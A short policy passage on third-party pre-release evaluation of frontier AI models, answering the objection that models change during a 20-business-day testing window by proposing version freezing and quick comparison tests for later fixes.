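Charnock and colleagues raise the other objection, that a model may change so much during 20 business days that the evaluator tests the wrong version. A developer can avoid this by freezing the version it plans to release and saving later improvements for the next one. Customers would then get a slightly older model. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, it rises by about 23% in four weeks, so the delay is a real but modest disadvantage for a company in close competition.

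If the developer finds a security flaw or a dangerous behaviour during the evaluation window, it should fix the problem even though the model will then differ from the version under test. The evaluator can compare the old and new versions with quick tests and repeat its deeper tests only where the results differ. If the developer keeps making large changes until the last day, there is no stable version to evaluate. The model isn't ready for release, and the window should restart once there is a stable version.
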